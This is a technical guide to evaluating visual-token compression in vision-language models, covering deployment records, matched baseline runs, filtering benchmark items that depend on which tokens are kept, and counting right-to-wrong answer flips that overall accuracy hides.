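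Neither this documentation nor the studies by Zhang and colleagues and others describe an incident in public use traced to visual-token compression. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a constructed driving scene. The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety, because a wrong answer does not show which tokens were missing, and an operator who does not log the token budget could not later link the error to compression.

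### The deployment record

The record should contain enough detail for someone else to rebuild the system and get the same number of visual tokens from the same input. The example follows vLLM's recipe for Nemotron Nano 2 VL.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version and number format | Nemotron Nano 2 VL, 12 billion parameters, BF16 (a 16-bit format), plus the revision of the model files |
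| Resizing and frame sampling | 2 frames per second, at most 128 frames |
| Compressor | Efficient Video Sampling |
| Layer | Between the encoder and the language model |
| Scoring rule | Difference from the previous frame; ignores the question |
| Token budget | 25% of each video's tokens, but at least one full frame |
| Rules that change the budget | None for load; very short clips keep a larger share |
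| Serving software | vLLM, with its exact version and the full launch command |

The revision of the model files matters because the default token budget can change under the same model name. A proposed change on the Hugging Face page for Google's Gemma 4 31B would raise the default from 280 to 1,120 tokens per image, so teams that downloaded the model before and after the change would be testing different systems.

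The layer where tokens are compressed and the rule used to score them need separate entries, because the layer does not determine whether the rule uses the question. OpenVINO's CDPruner compresses tokens just after the encoder and uses the question to do so, although the survey *Efficient Inference for Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats compression at that point as independent of the question.

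If compression happens at several layers, the record also has to include what each percentage is a fraction of. Zhang and colleagues define every share as a fraction of the original tokens, so a schedule of 50% followed by 25% reduces LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens to 288 and then to 144. Someone who read the second figure as a quarter of the remaining tokens would get 72.

For a hosted service, the tester can record the full model name, the date, every image setting and the token count that the service returns. Billed tokens may need converting back to patches. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI multiplies the patch count by 1.2, so it bills an image of 2,500 patches as 3,000 tokens. Anthropic offers a setting that rejects an oversized image with an error instead of shrinking it, so a tester can confirm that the service did not downscale the image.

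### Choosing the full-token reference

For LLaVA-1.5, the full-token reference is its usual 576 visual tokens. The Qwen-VL models already compress the image by design. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder splits the image into patches 14 pixels on a side, and a trained layer merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Acceleration Cause Hidden Instability in Vision Language Models?*, left token-reduction methods out of their Qwen tests for this reason. *VisionSelector* (2025) instead treats Qwen2.5-VL's normal output as 100% and measures added compressors against it. This is better for testing a deployment, because the tester wants to know what the added compressor changes. The language model learned to work with merged tokens, so simply removing the merging layer would not produce a working "uncompressed" Qwen.

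The reference still depends on the image-size limits. *VisionSelector* allowed each image between 256 and 2,048 tokens. Scanned documents in the DocVQA benchmark averaged about 1,952 tokens, and images in ScienceQA, a set of science questions, averaged 323. Keeping 30% of the tokens therefore leaves, on average, roughly 585 for a document and 97 for a science image.

A low limit on tokens per image can hide failures caused by compression. Suppose an operator caps every image at 512 tokens and then adds a compressor. If the cap has already made an invoice illegible, the model answers wrongly with and without the compressor, so the item does not count as a loss. The main comparison should keep the cap because it is part of the deployed system. An extra run without the cap will show how much the resizing lowers accuracy.

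The same reasoning applies to other models with built-in compression:

- **InternVL3.5-Flash:** The reference is Flash itself with the router fixed at 256 tokens for every tile. The ordinary InternVL3.5 is a less suitable reference because the training that added the router may have changed other weights too. *ViCO* (2025), which trains a router of this kind, reports that the model kept 99.6% of its performance when the router chose and 97.6% when every tile was compressed.
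- **Gemma 4:** According to Google's *Vision understanding*, the model averages each block of three by three patches into one token, and users can choose budgets from 70 to 1,120 tokens. The largest budget is the natural reference, although a smaller one also lowers the resolution.
- **Hosted models:** The highest detail setting is usually the only reference available. Comparing it with a lower setting measures the effect of that setting but cannot detect a compressor that runs in both.

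### The matched run

The two runs should differ only in the compressor. They should use the same weights, number format, prompts, image files, resizing, software version and decoding settings, which control how the model picks each next word from its probabilities. For the reference run, the tester sets the video pruning rate to 0 in vLLM and SGLang, or the pruning ratio to 0 in OpenVINO. OpenVINO also treats any ratio outside 0 to 99 as 0, so an operator who enters 100 gets the full-token model.

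Turning on a compressor can change more than the tokens. FastV and similar methods need attention weights, which the fastest attention software does not store, so the compressed run may use a different implementation with slightly different rounding. Running the compressor with a budget equal to the full token count tests for such differences. The answers should match the reference, apart from chance variation. If they don't, something besides token removal differs between the runs.

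Three controls help to explain the losses that remain.

**Running the full-token model twice** measures how much its answers vary by chance. Suppose it answers 800 of 1,000 items correctly on the first run. On the second run it gets 10 of those 800 wrong, while the compressed model gets 50 of them wrong. Chance could then account for about 10 of the 50 losses. This control matters most when decoding is random. NVIDIA recommends a temperature of 0.6 for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni's "thinking" mode, so the model samples its words and can answer the same request differently each time. In that case, the tester needs to run each item several times with and without compression and compare how often the answers are right.

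**Random token removal** separates the effect of which tokens are kept from the effect of how many are kept. The tester keeps K random tokens at the same layer as the compressor, in their original order, and repeats this with several random draws. If the compressor also merges tokens, the random version should merge the tokens it doesn't keep in the same way. If random removal loses about as many correct answers as the compressor, having too few tokens may explain most of the losses. If it loses far fewer, the compressor's scoring rule is doing harm.

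**Plain downsampling** tests whether a failure also occurs without a token compressor. The tester shrinks the image until the ordinary model would produce about K tokens. If the answer is still right, about K tokens could hold the needed detail, and the compressor failed to preserve it. If the answer is wrong, the question may need more resolution.

The way to downsample depends on the model. Qwen2.5-VL produces one token for each area of 28 by 28 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 gives 64 tokens. *VisionSelector* uses a minimum of 256 tokens, though, and the software would enlarge the image to reach it, so the tester also has to reduce that minimum. LLaVA-1.5 always produces 576 tokens. The tester can shrink the image to 112 by 112 pixels, which is 64 patches' worth of detail, and then enlarge it to the usual 336 by 336, but this matches only the detail and not the number of tokens.

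### A separate run for every budget

Accuracy can fall slowly at first and then quickly as the token budget shrinks. In *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 with four compressors, using only questions that the model answered correctly with the image and incorrectly with a black image in its place. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered images, averaged over the four compressors.

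| Tokens kept | Open questions from TextVQA | Multiple-choice questions from VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 576 (no compression) | 92.0% | 98.0% |
| 192 | 88.1% | 96.1% |
| 128 | 85.4% | 94.4% |
| 64 | 79.6% | 89.8% |
| 32 | 67.8% | 80.7% |
| 16 | 49.4% | 66.6% |

A test at 192 visual tokens would be a poor guide to accuracy at 32, even for choosing the better of two compressors. On open questions from VQAv2, a compressor called FlowCut scored 86.2% at 192 tokens and another, PruMerge, scored 84.1%. At 32 tokens, FlowCut scored 58.7% and PruMerge scored 66.1%.

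If a system lowers its token budget under load, the tester should run the whole test at each budget level in use, holding it fixed during each run. A test on the live system during a quiet hour would probably measure only the highest budget. If the budget varies continuously, the runs should include the lowest value the system allows and several values above it. When the image content determines the budget, as in InternVL3.5-Flash, the tester should log the number of tokens kept for each item and check whether losses are concentrated among the items that kept the fewest tokens.

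### Research code and deployed code

The accuracies in the table come from simulated compression. After a compressor had chosen or merged its K tokens, Yan and colleagues filled each of the 576 original positions with a copy of the most similar kept token. The language model therefore still processed 576 visual tokens. Keeping the sequence length constant helps to isolate the effect of lost content, but it saves the language model no work, so there is no reason to do it in deployment. vLLM's video pruning, for example, shortens the sequence and then recalculates the positions.

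The copies can also change how much attention each piece of evidence receives. Suppose token i has a raw attention score s_i and appears n_i times. Ignoring the text and any effect of position, its copies together receive a share of

n_i e^(s_i) / Σ_j n_j e^(s_j)

In a shortened sequence, every n is 1. If a patch of sky fills 200 positions in the simulation and a route number fills 2, the sky receives 100 times as much attention even when their raw scores are equal. In the shortened sequence, they would receive the same amount. But the copies also preserve more of the image's layout, which could help the model, so the simulation could produce either more or fewer failures than a deployed compressor.

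Yan and colleagues also chose the budget for their main LLaVA results separately for each compressor and question set, taking the smallest one that kept at least 80% of the full-token accuracy on clean images. A deployed system may use one budget for every request, even for kinds of question that need a much larger one.

The decisive test should therefore use the deployed code. Research code is still useful for diagnosis, especially since OpenVINO's interface does not yet expose individual token scores. Before using research code to explain a failure, the tester can check that the same items fail in both implementations.

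## Choosing test items that depend on which tokens are kept

A matched comparison finds few failures if the model can answer most test items from almost any set of visual tokens. Common benchmarks contain many such items, so a compressor that picks tokens badly can score almost as well as one that picks them well. To tell the two apart, a tester needs selection-sensitive items, whose answers depend on which visual tokens the compressor keeps. Researchers have proposed finding these items by shrinking the image or by removing tokens at random.

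### Why most benchmark items survive

POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs, is a poor test of how well a compressor chooses tokens. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) deleted three-quarters of the visual tokens at random, and the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 and a small Qwen3 model fell by only about 3%. A compressor that loses 3% on POPE while keeping a quarter of the tokens has therefore done no better than random deletion.

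Other benchmarks have the same problem. *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that LLaVA-1.5 kept 95.0% of its performance across eight benchmark scores when 75% of its tokens were removed at random, and 89.1% when 87.5% were removed. Random removal and simple pooling beat purpose-built compressors on nearly two-thirds of the benchmarks. *Can Visual Input Be Compressed?* (2025) also found that random removal was competitive and that no compressor was best everywhere.

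One reason a test item may not depend on which tokens are kept is that the evidence for its answer is often spread across the image. Lan and colleagues took POPE questions about objects that were in the photograph and blacked out the object. LLaVA-1.5 still answered "yes" 87% of the time, compared with 97% on the original photographs. With a black box over the object and its immediate surroundings, it answered "yes" 71% of the time. The rest of the scene was often enough to suggest the object, so a compressor could drop every patch that shows it and still pass. The models rarely needed particular parts of the image, although their accuracy fell to near chance without any image.

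### Items that break when the image shrinks

VTC-Bench is a method for filtering existing benchmarks. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Using the Right Benchmark*, developed it after comparing four compressors with plain downsampling on Qwen2-VL-7B. The compressors were FastV, VisionZip, PruMerge+ (a variant of PruMerge) and DART, which drops tokens that largely duplicate others. To match a compressor that removes a share C of the tokens, the researchers divided each side of the image by D, where

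1/D² = 1 − C

Halving each side thus matches a 75% reduction, and dividing each side by three matches an 88.89% reduction. The averages below show the share of full-token performance that remained across eight benchmarks, including ChartQA, which consists of questions about charts.

| Tokens removed | Downsampling, average | Best compressor, average | Downsampling, ChartQA score | VisionZip, ChartQA score |
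|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91.0% | 84.9% | 65.0 | 66.9 |
| 88.89% | 77.6% | 72.5% | 24.8 | 48.4 |
| 93.75% | 71.0% | 63.2% | 12.7 | 28.0 |

Downsampling scored higher on average because most questions need only a coarse view. On ChartQA the compressors scored higher, probably because shrinking blurs every label equally while a compressor can keep some labels sharp. But compressors do not always do better when a question needs detail. On OCRBench, a test of reading text, downsampling scored 48.8 at 88.89% reduction and the best compressor scored 41.0.

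Liao and colleagues then used downsampling to sort the items. They discarded those that Qwen2-VL answered wrongly at the original resolution and split the rest by whether the model still answered correctly on the downsampled image. The table shows each compressor's average accuracy on the two groups.

| Compressor | 75% removed: survives shrinking | 75% removed: breaks | 88.89% removed: survives shrinking | 88.89% removed: breaks |
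|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastV | 85.3% | 51.1% | 77.8% | 38.9% |
| VisionZip | 87.2% | 49.8% | 78.6% | 43.4% |
| PruMerge+ | 84.6% | 50.7% | 78.0% | 41.3% |
| DART | 85.5% | 53.6% | 78.6% | 41.3% |

Items that a model gets wrong when the image is downsampled are much harder for all four compressors, and they can distinguish the compressors more clearly. On ChartQA at 75% reduction, VisionZip leads FastV by 8.8 points on the whole benchmark and by 16.2 points on these items.

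The split can't support Liao and colleagues' further conclusion that the compressors beat downsampling on difficult items. Downsampling scores 0% on that group by definition, so even guessing would beat it. On the POPE items in that group at 88.89% reduction, FastV scored 46.8%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

The questions that models got wrong under compression often required several details at once, such as finding the wettest month in a rainfall chart or counting the types of fruit in a bowl. Those they still answered correctly tended to involve larger shapes or a single comparison. Brightness, contrast, colourfulness and image size did not differ noticeably between the two groups, so a tester cannot find difficult items by looking for busy or dark pictures.

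The filter should run on the model under test. When Liao and colleagues applied the groups from Qwen2-VL to LLaVA-OneVision, the difference between the groups at 75% reduction was 20 to 26 points, compared with 36 to 39 for Qwen2-VL with the same three compressors and five benchmarks. Some of the smaller difference may be unrelated to compression, because the groups still included items that LLaVA-OneVision gets wrong with all its tokens.

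Downsampling mainly finds items that need fine detail. It can miss an item about a fairly large object in a corner, because the object remains recognisable in a smaller image but disappears if the compressor drops the tokens for that corner.

### Removing tokens at random, ten times

Random-Pass@k tests the dependence on token choice directly. It is part of PAA-Bench, a framework that Li and colleagues proposed in *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* in October 2026. The k is the number of random trials, which they set to ten:

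1. Run the full-token model and keep only the items it answers correctly.
2. For each item, keep K visual tokens at random, drop the others and ask the question again.
3. Repeat this with new random sets until there are ten answers. The model, budget, layer and decoding settings stay the same.
4. Count the correct answers. Items with 8 to 10 are easy, those with 4 to 7 are medium, and those with 0 to 3 are hard.

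Li and colleagues give three examples from LLaVA-1.5 with 32 tokens. The model correctly counted the beds in a room in nine of ten trials and answered "0" in the other. When asked what a truck was selling, it gave the correct answer, "ice cream", seven times, but said "food" twice and "coffee" once. It correctly named the colour of a man's handkerchief, orange, only once and said "white" six times. A correct answer to the handkerchief question therefore probably means that the compressor kept something useful, but a correct answer to the bed question is little evidence of this.

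With 64 tokens on LLaVA-1.5, easy items made up more than 80% of POPE, MME and the English version of MMBench, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. On TextVQA, 48.49% of the items were hard. The groups depend on the token budget. The hard share of TextVQA fell to 31.80% with 128 tokens and rose to 61.30% with 32. Some benchmarks remained mostly easy even with 32 tokens, such as ScienceQA, where 82.58% of items were easy.

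Compressors differed much more on the harder items in the share of originally correct answers they preserved. On LLaVA-1.5 with 64 tokens, the gap between the best and worst compressor was 6.9 percentage points on easy items, 18.8 on medium and 27.6 on hard. A benchmark made up mostly of easy items will largely hide these differences.

Ten trials give only a rough label. An item that the model answers correctly in 70% of random token removals has a 38% chance of eight or more successes, which would label it easy. To check how much the labels vary, Li and colleagues ran 40 more trials on three benchmarks at three budgets. On average, the new labels matched the original ones for 89.1% of items. Agreement was lowest on TextVQA with 128 tokens, at 81.2%. More trials are worth running for items close to a boundary, or when the hard group will be used to choose between two compressors.

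### The probability behind the count

We can see why some items are easy with a simple probability model. Suppose an image has M patches, N of which are each enough to answer the question, and random removal keeps B patches, where B is the token budget (written K elsewhere). The vision-language model fails only if all B kept patches come from the other M − N patches.

There are C(M, B) ways to choose B patches from M, and C(M − N, B) of them avoid every useful patch. All choices are equally likely, so the chance of success is

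p = 1 − C(M − N, B) / C(M, B)

With M = 576 and B = 64, random removal drops 512 patches. If only one patch is sufficient, the chance of dropping it is 512/576, so p = 64/576, or about 11%. With ten sufficient patches, all ten must be among the dropped ones:

512/576 × 511/575 × … × 503/567 ≈ 0.305

This gives p ≈ 70%. The same calculation for other cases gives these chances of success:

| Sufficient patches | 32 kept | 64 kept | 128 kept |
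|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 43.8% | 69.5% | 92.1% |
| 30 | 82.8% | 97.4% | Over 99.9% |

An object that covers thirty patches, only about 5% of the image, can still produce an easy item if any one of those patches is enough to identify it. With 64 tokens kept, the expected result is nearly ten successes out of ten.

The formula also shows how much good selection can add. A perfect compressor succeeds every time, so it beats random removal by at most 1 − p. With 64 tokens kept, that is about 89 percentage points for an item with one sufficient patch, 30 for an item with ten, and less than 3 for an item with thirty. A test made up mostly of easy items, which have many sufficient patches, will therefore show little difference between a good compressor and random removal.

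### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that a single patch can be enough. Many questions need several patches together. If an answer depends on two particular patches, the chance that random removal keeps both is

64/576 × 63/575 ≈ 1.2%

For three patches it is about 0.13%. A comparison of rainfall across twelve months may need evidence from twelve places, and adding one of them to an otherwise poor selection may not help. *How Much Can We Prune?* uses the working assumption that each extra token helps less than the one before, and lists such complementary clues as an exception. Its other exceptions are entangled tokens, whose contents are mixed together, and extra tokens that distract the model.

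Tokens also carry information from other patches, so an item can be easier than the formula predicts, and the number of patches that show an object is only a rough estimate of N.

A model that has lost all the evidence for a yes-or-no question will also guess, often giving the same answer each time. If that answer is "no", an item whose correct answer is "no" will pass all ten trials even if it depends heavily on the image, while a similar item whose correct answer is "yes" will look hard. The tester can check for this by counting correct "yes" and "no" answers separately in each group.

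These problems mean that a tester can't infer the number of sufficient patches from the count, but it still measures how often the model succeeds, whatever the reason. A low count also doesn't prove that the budget is too small. *How Much Can We Prune?* describes a search for a good set of tokens that takes about half an hour per image on a high-end graphics processor. The search preserved much more performance than existing compressors did at the same budgets, especially on documents, charts and diagrams. If every compressor fails a hard item, such a search can help show whether any selection would have worked.

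### Removing items that need no image

Some questions can be answered from their wording or from general knowledge. They can still be answered whichever visual tokens are removed, so they add nothing to a test of compression. *MMGist* (2026) measured this by collecting eight answers per item without the image. Accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge.

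Filters for such items differ in how many correct answers they require before discarding one:

- *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) flagged an item if any of five models answered it correctly without the image. This rule flagged 46.1% of 4,751 questions, and between 38.3% and 45.6% when the researchers left out one model.
- *DRScaffold* (2026) dropped an item only if both of two models answered it correctly.
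- *DatBench* (2026) tested its items on 27 models without images. On AI2D, nearly all the models could answer a substantial number of the questions.

The first rule removes many items because of lucky guesses. If five models guess independently on a question with four options, at least one is right 76% of the time, while two models are both right only 6% of the time. Repeated attempts also help identify lucky guesses. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model without the images passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, but passed only 4 all three times.

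A tester can screen items with the deployed model, because another model's general knowledge does not help the deployed model answer when a patch is missing. The tester runs the deployed model several times without the image, changing the order of the options each time, and removes the items it consistently gets right.

A test "without the image" can either remove all the visual tokens (a text-only test) or keep the same number of tokens but remove the picture's content (a black-image test). Yan and colleagues used a black-image test to build the question sets described earlier. They tried one question per image, with all 576 tokens in both runs, and stopped once each set had 1,000 passing items.

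Replacing an image with a blank one can give very different results from removing it. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) asked models to choose driving actions based on pictures of a road. One small model, SmolVLM, made the same choice in 90.3% of cases when the picture was replaced with a grey rectangle, but in only 9.7% when it was removed. In *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025), Ovis2-8B scored 48.4% on a language task with no image and 0% with an empty one.

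| | Text-only test | Black-image test |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Question alone | Question and a full set of visual tokens |
| Main risk | The model refuses or breaks the answer format, so the item wrongly appears to need the image | The model treats the blackness as evidence, so "no" or "black" may be right by accident |

Empty and invalid replies can greatly exaggerate how much a test item depends on its image. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 78.9% of questions without an image. In *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026), one model's accuracy with real images was 65.6 points higher than with no image but only 15.6 points higher than with a grey one, largely because it often failed to give a valid answer when it had no image. Counting empty and invalid replies separately avoids mistaking them for evidence that the item needs the image.

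The black-image test is closer to compressed inference because the language model still receives some visual tokens in both cases. It is less suitable for yes-or-no questions about objects, because a black image contains no objects, which makes "no" a reasonable answer. Yan and colleagues left yes-or-no questions out of both of their sets from VQAv2. It is safer to run both tests and inspect the items on which they disagree than to rely on either test alone.

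Paired images avoid much of the problem. *Beyond Correct Answers* asks the same question about two images with opposite correct answers. A model that cannot see the images and always gives the same valid answer gets exactly one of each pair right, so it fails every pair if both answers must be right.

These filters cannot replace Random-Pass@k, because they show that the model needs an image but not that it needs particular tokens. The models tested by Lan and colleagues did little better than chance on POPE without an image, yet two of them lost only about 3% of their accuracy when only a random quarter of the visual tokens were kept.

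### Right answers by luck

The first step of Random-Pass@k keeps every item that the full-token model answers correctly, including those it gets right by luck. A lucky answer is likely to change under any disturbance, so the item will look sensitive to token choice even if no choice of tokens would help.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 700 of 1,000 four-option questions and guesses the other 300. About 75 guesses will be right, so 775 items will pass the first step. If the model guesses afresh in each random trial, each correctly guessed item has a 78% chance of three successes or fewer, so about 58 of the 75 will join the hard group. If 8% of the 700 known items, or 56, are also hard, lucky guesses will make up about half of the hard group.

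Even when all visual tokens are kept, answers are unstable enough to make this a concern. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, made 27 altered versions of each image using small shifts, crops, rescaling, rotations and overlaid text. Shifting a photograph of butterflies by two pixels changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer from "yes" to "no". On a benchmark of paired images, at least one altered version changed that model's answer for 36% of the images, compared with 23% for LLaVA-1.5. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports a similar figure, 37.6%, on another benchmark.

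However, on average only 7% of the single alterations changed the answer for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 4% for LLaVA-1.5. Hard items fail at least seven of ten random removals, so ordinary instability could explain most of them only if it were concentrated in a small group of items. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the answers to about half of the items never changed under any alteration of the image or rewording of the question, while the answers to some changed very often. The stable answers were also much more likely to be right.

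Before any compression, the tester runs the full-token model on several harmless variants of each item to check that its correct answers are not lucky. These variants can be made by shifting the image a few pixels, adding thin padding or rewording the question. Repeating the identical input is not enough, because a model with random sampling turned off will usually repeat a lucky answer. Rotation and overlaid text are poor choices, since rotation can change the correct answer to a question about direction and text can act as an instruction.

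| Full-token answer on harmless variants | Answer after random removal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays right | Mostly right | Easy item |
| Stays right | Mostly wrong | The answer depends on which tokens remain |
| Often changes | Mostly wrong | Luck or general instability |

Large differences between compressors on hard items are some evidence that the results aren't all luck. If the model were only guessing on these items, every compressor should score near the guessing rate. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because a compressor that barely alters the model's calculations could reproduce the uncompressed model's lucky answers, and so appear better than one that alters them more.

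Discarding every unstable item would exclude real failures, because a user still receives a wrong answer when compression turns an uncertain correct answer into an incorrect one. The tester can report the hard group's results with and without the unstable items. If leaving them out reverses the ranking of two compressors, the original ranking did not reliably measure how well they select tokens.

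### How filtering changes the scores

Estimating how often users will meet a failure requires an unfiltered sample of real requests, because filtering changes the mix of easy and hard items. Suppose a test has 800 easy, 120 medium and 80 hard items, and compression causes failures on 2%, 20% and 50% of them, respectively. That is 80 failures in 1,000 items, or 8%. The average of the three group rates is 24%, and a test of only hard items would give 50%. The 8% applies to users only if their requests have the same mix as the test.

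Filtering also puts the method used as the filter at a disadvantage. VTC-Bench selects items that downsampling got wrong, so downsampling scores zero on them. Random removal likewise does badly on hard items because its own failures defined them as hard. On LLaVA-1.5, random removal's average score across the three groups was about 56% with 128 tokens and 55% with 32, although the share of correct answers it preserved fell from 85.6% to 73.8%. A tester who uses random removal as a control should measure it on new random draws, not on the ten that defined the groups.

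Because the groups change with the budget, a tighter budget can look better. As the budget fell from 128 tokens to 32, SparseVLM's average over the three groups rose from 82.1% to 86.7%, while the share of correct answers it preserved fell from 94.4% to 91.6%. The hard group at 32 tokens contained many items that had been easier at 128. To compare budgets, the tester can define the groups once, at the tightest budget tested, and run every budget on the same items.

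Averages over small groups of items need particular care because a single answer could move them by several points. On POPE with a fifth of the tokens kept, Li and colleagues report group averages for Qwen3-VL-2B of 100% with the compressor CDPruner, 77.78% with VisionZip and 66.67% with DivPrune. These percentages match simple fractions, which suggests that one or more of the groups held only a few items. Publishing the number of items beside each score would let readers see how large each group was.

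## Comparing the two sets of answers item by item

Once the full-token and compressed models have answered the same items, the tester can count the items that only the full-token model got right. Overall accuracy can hide these losses because the compressed model may get other items right that the full-token model got wrong. Accuracy can fall by less than one percentage point even when the compressed model misses one in fourteen of the items that the full-token model got right.

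### What the accuracy difference leaves out

Suppose a test has 1,000 items and the full-token model answers 700 of them correctly. With compression, the model gets 50 of those 700 wrong and 42 of the other 300 right.

| | Compressed right | Compressed wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full-token right** | 650 | 50 (losses) | 700 |
| **Full-token wrong** | 42 (gains) | 258 | 300 |
| **Total** | 692 | 308 | 1,000 |

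For N items with L losses and G gains,

compressed accuracy = full-token accuracy − L/N + G/N

which here is 70.0% − 5.0% + 4.2% = 69.2%. Accuracy falls by only 0.8 points, but the model has lost 50 of its 700 right answers, or 7.1%.

With up to 300 possible gains, the same two accuracy scores would be consistent with anywhere from 8 to 308 losses. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proves that similar accuracy cannot guarantee similar behaviour on individual items in quantised language models, whose weights take up fewer bits than the original's.

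Two common summary figures treat gains differently. Correctness preservation, the measure used in PAA-Bench, is the share of the full-token model's right answers that stay right, here 650/700 = 92.9%. Relative accuracy divides the new accuracy by the old, here 692/700 = 98.9%. The two are related by

relative accuracy = correctness preservation + G / (right answers before compression)

so the 6-point difference between them consists entirely of gains. A developer who reports that a compressed model "keeps 98.9% of its performance" may be describing a model that has lost 7.1% of its right answers.

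Quantised language models have the same problem. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that many answers changed between right and wrong even where accuracy had hardly changed. They called these answers "flips". Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed language model and its original. The median share of items that flipped was about five times the median change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they had answered different items correctly.

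### How many answers compressors break

Sun and colleagues made this comparison for vision-language models in 2025. They tested LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL with five token compressors and three quantisation methods, but ran the token compressors only on the two LLaVA models. The compressors were FastV, PyramidDrop, SparseVLM, VisionZip and HiRED, which uses attention to divide a token budget among the parts of a high-resolution image. The settings were fairly mild, with VisionZip and SparseVLM keeping 192 tokens, FastV half and HiRED a fifth.

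The ten benchmarks were VQAv2, GQA, TextVQA, POPE, ScienceQA, AI2D, MMMU, MMBench, OK-VQA (which requires outside knowledge), and VizWiz (which uses photographs taken by blind people). Together they have about 260,000 questions, 214,354 of them from VQAv2, but the averages weight each benchmark equally.

The study uses two measures:

- The **divergence ratio** is the share of all items on which the compressed model's answer differs from the original model's, whether or not either is right.
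- The **negative divergence ratio** is the share of all items that go from right to wrong, or L/N.

The study's abstract describes the second measure as a share of the changed answers, but its definition and results use a share of all items. In the worked case, the measure would be 5.0%, while 7.1% of the right answers are lost.

| Compressor | LLaVA-1.5: accuracy drop | Answers changed | Items broken | LLaVA-NeXT: accuracy drop | Answers changed | Items broken |
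|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastV | 0.69 | 7.00% | 2.14% | 0.70 | 5.25% | 1.70% |
| PyramidDrop | 0.54 | 9.91% | 2.87% | 0.21 | 9.06% | 2.52% |
| SparseVLM | 0.78 | 12.22% | 3.59% | 0.86 | 11.08% | 3.38% |
| VisionZip | 0.76 | 13.80% | 4.07% | 0.78 | 13.00% | 3.91% |
| HiRED | 0.56 | 18.23% | 5.29% | 1.75 | 17.71% | 5.82% |

On LLaVA-1.5, PyramidDrop and HiRED lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount (0.54 and 0.56 points), but HiRED gave wrong answers to almost twice as many items that the full-token model had answered correctly. The full-token model's average score was 60.3%, so HiRED lost nearly 9% of that model's correct answers.

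Individual benchmarks show larger contrasts. On MMMU, which has 900 items, HiRED lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 0.62 points but turned 90 of its 326 correct answers, more than a quarter, into wrong ones. Many of the 326 were probably lucky guesses, since the model scored only 36% on a mostly multiple-choice test. With VisionZip, LLaVA-NeXT's POPE score rose by 0.82 points even though its answers to 1.53% of the items went from right to wrong.

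The compressors mostly caused failures on different items. The questions that fail with one compressor are therefore a poor predictor of which will fail with another, and a tester who changes compressor has to run the whole comparison again.

Sun and colleagues do not report a repeat run of the full-token models, so some of the losses may be chance variation. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, measured this variation in Llama-3.1 8B, a language model, on 25,282 text questions. Running the same command twice flipped 1.3% of the scores, and changing the hardware or serving software flipped up to 2.8%. FastV's results on LLaVA-NeXT imply a flip rate of about 2.7%, within that range, though chance probably flips fewer of LLaVA's answers because they are short. HiRED's flip rate on LLaVA-1.5 was about 10%, too high for chance variation of this size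 to explain.

### Separating changes of wording from changes of correctness

Many changed answers are no worse than the originals. HiRED changed 18.23% of LLaVA-1.5's answers and broke 5.29%, but accuracy fell by only 0.56 points, so it also fixed about 4.7%. The other 8% or so changed without affecting correctness. Some replaced one wrong answer with another, and others may have given the right answer in different words. On TextVQA, HiRED changed 42.58% of the answers, but for about 25% of all answers, the change didn't affect correctness. The shares of fixed and unaffected answers are estimates because some of the benchmarks give partial credit.

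*EffiVLM-BENCH* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measures "loyalty", how often the compressed model's predictions agree with the original's. With 40% of the tokens kept, loyalty was 80.6% for FastV, 80.5% for VisionZip and 83.1% for PruMerge+, averaged over three models and three benchmarks. With 1% kept, it fell to between 41% and 59%. Loyalty helps show how much users will notice a change, but correcting one of the original model's mistakes lowers the score as much as introducing a new one, and preserving the original's errors raises it.

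To count losses, the tester needs a scoring rule that ignores harmless differences in wording, and must choose it before comparing the models. The choice of rule can affect measured accuracy more than the compression does. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a language model's text, the model's measured accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems went from 23.2% to 56.6%. If a compressed model writes "The total is £40" where the original wrote "40", a strict rule may record a loss even though the answer is still right. The tester can catch such cases by reading the recorded losses, or a random sample if there are too many.

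Partial credit causes a similar problem. VQAv2 compares each answer with those of several people, so a change from "couch" to "sofa" can lower the score without making the answer wrong. The tester can either set a threshold for counting an answer as right or analyse the graded scores directly. For graded scores, Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which checks whether the average change in score is larger than randomly swapping the labels "original" and "compressed" would produce.

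A system's real requests usually have no answer key, so a person has to mark the answers. To find the losses, they need to check only the requests on which the two models disagree, because an answer that has not changed cannot be a loss. If the models disagree on 14% of 10,000 requests, checking those 1,400 is enough to find every loss.

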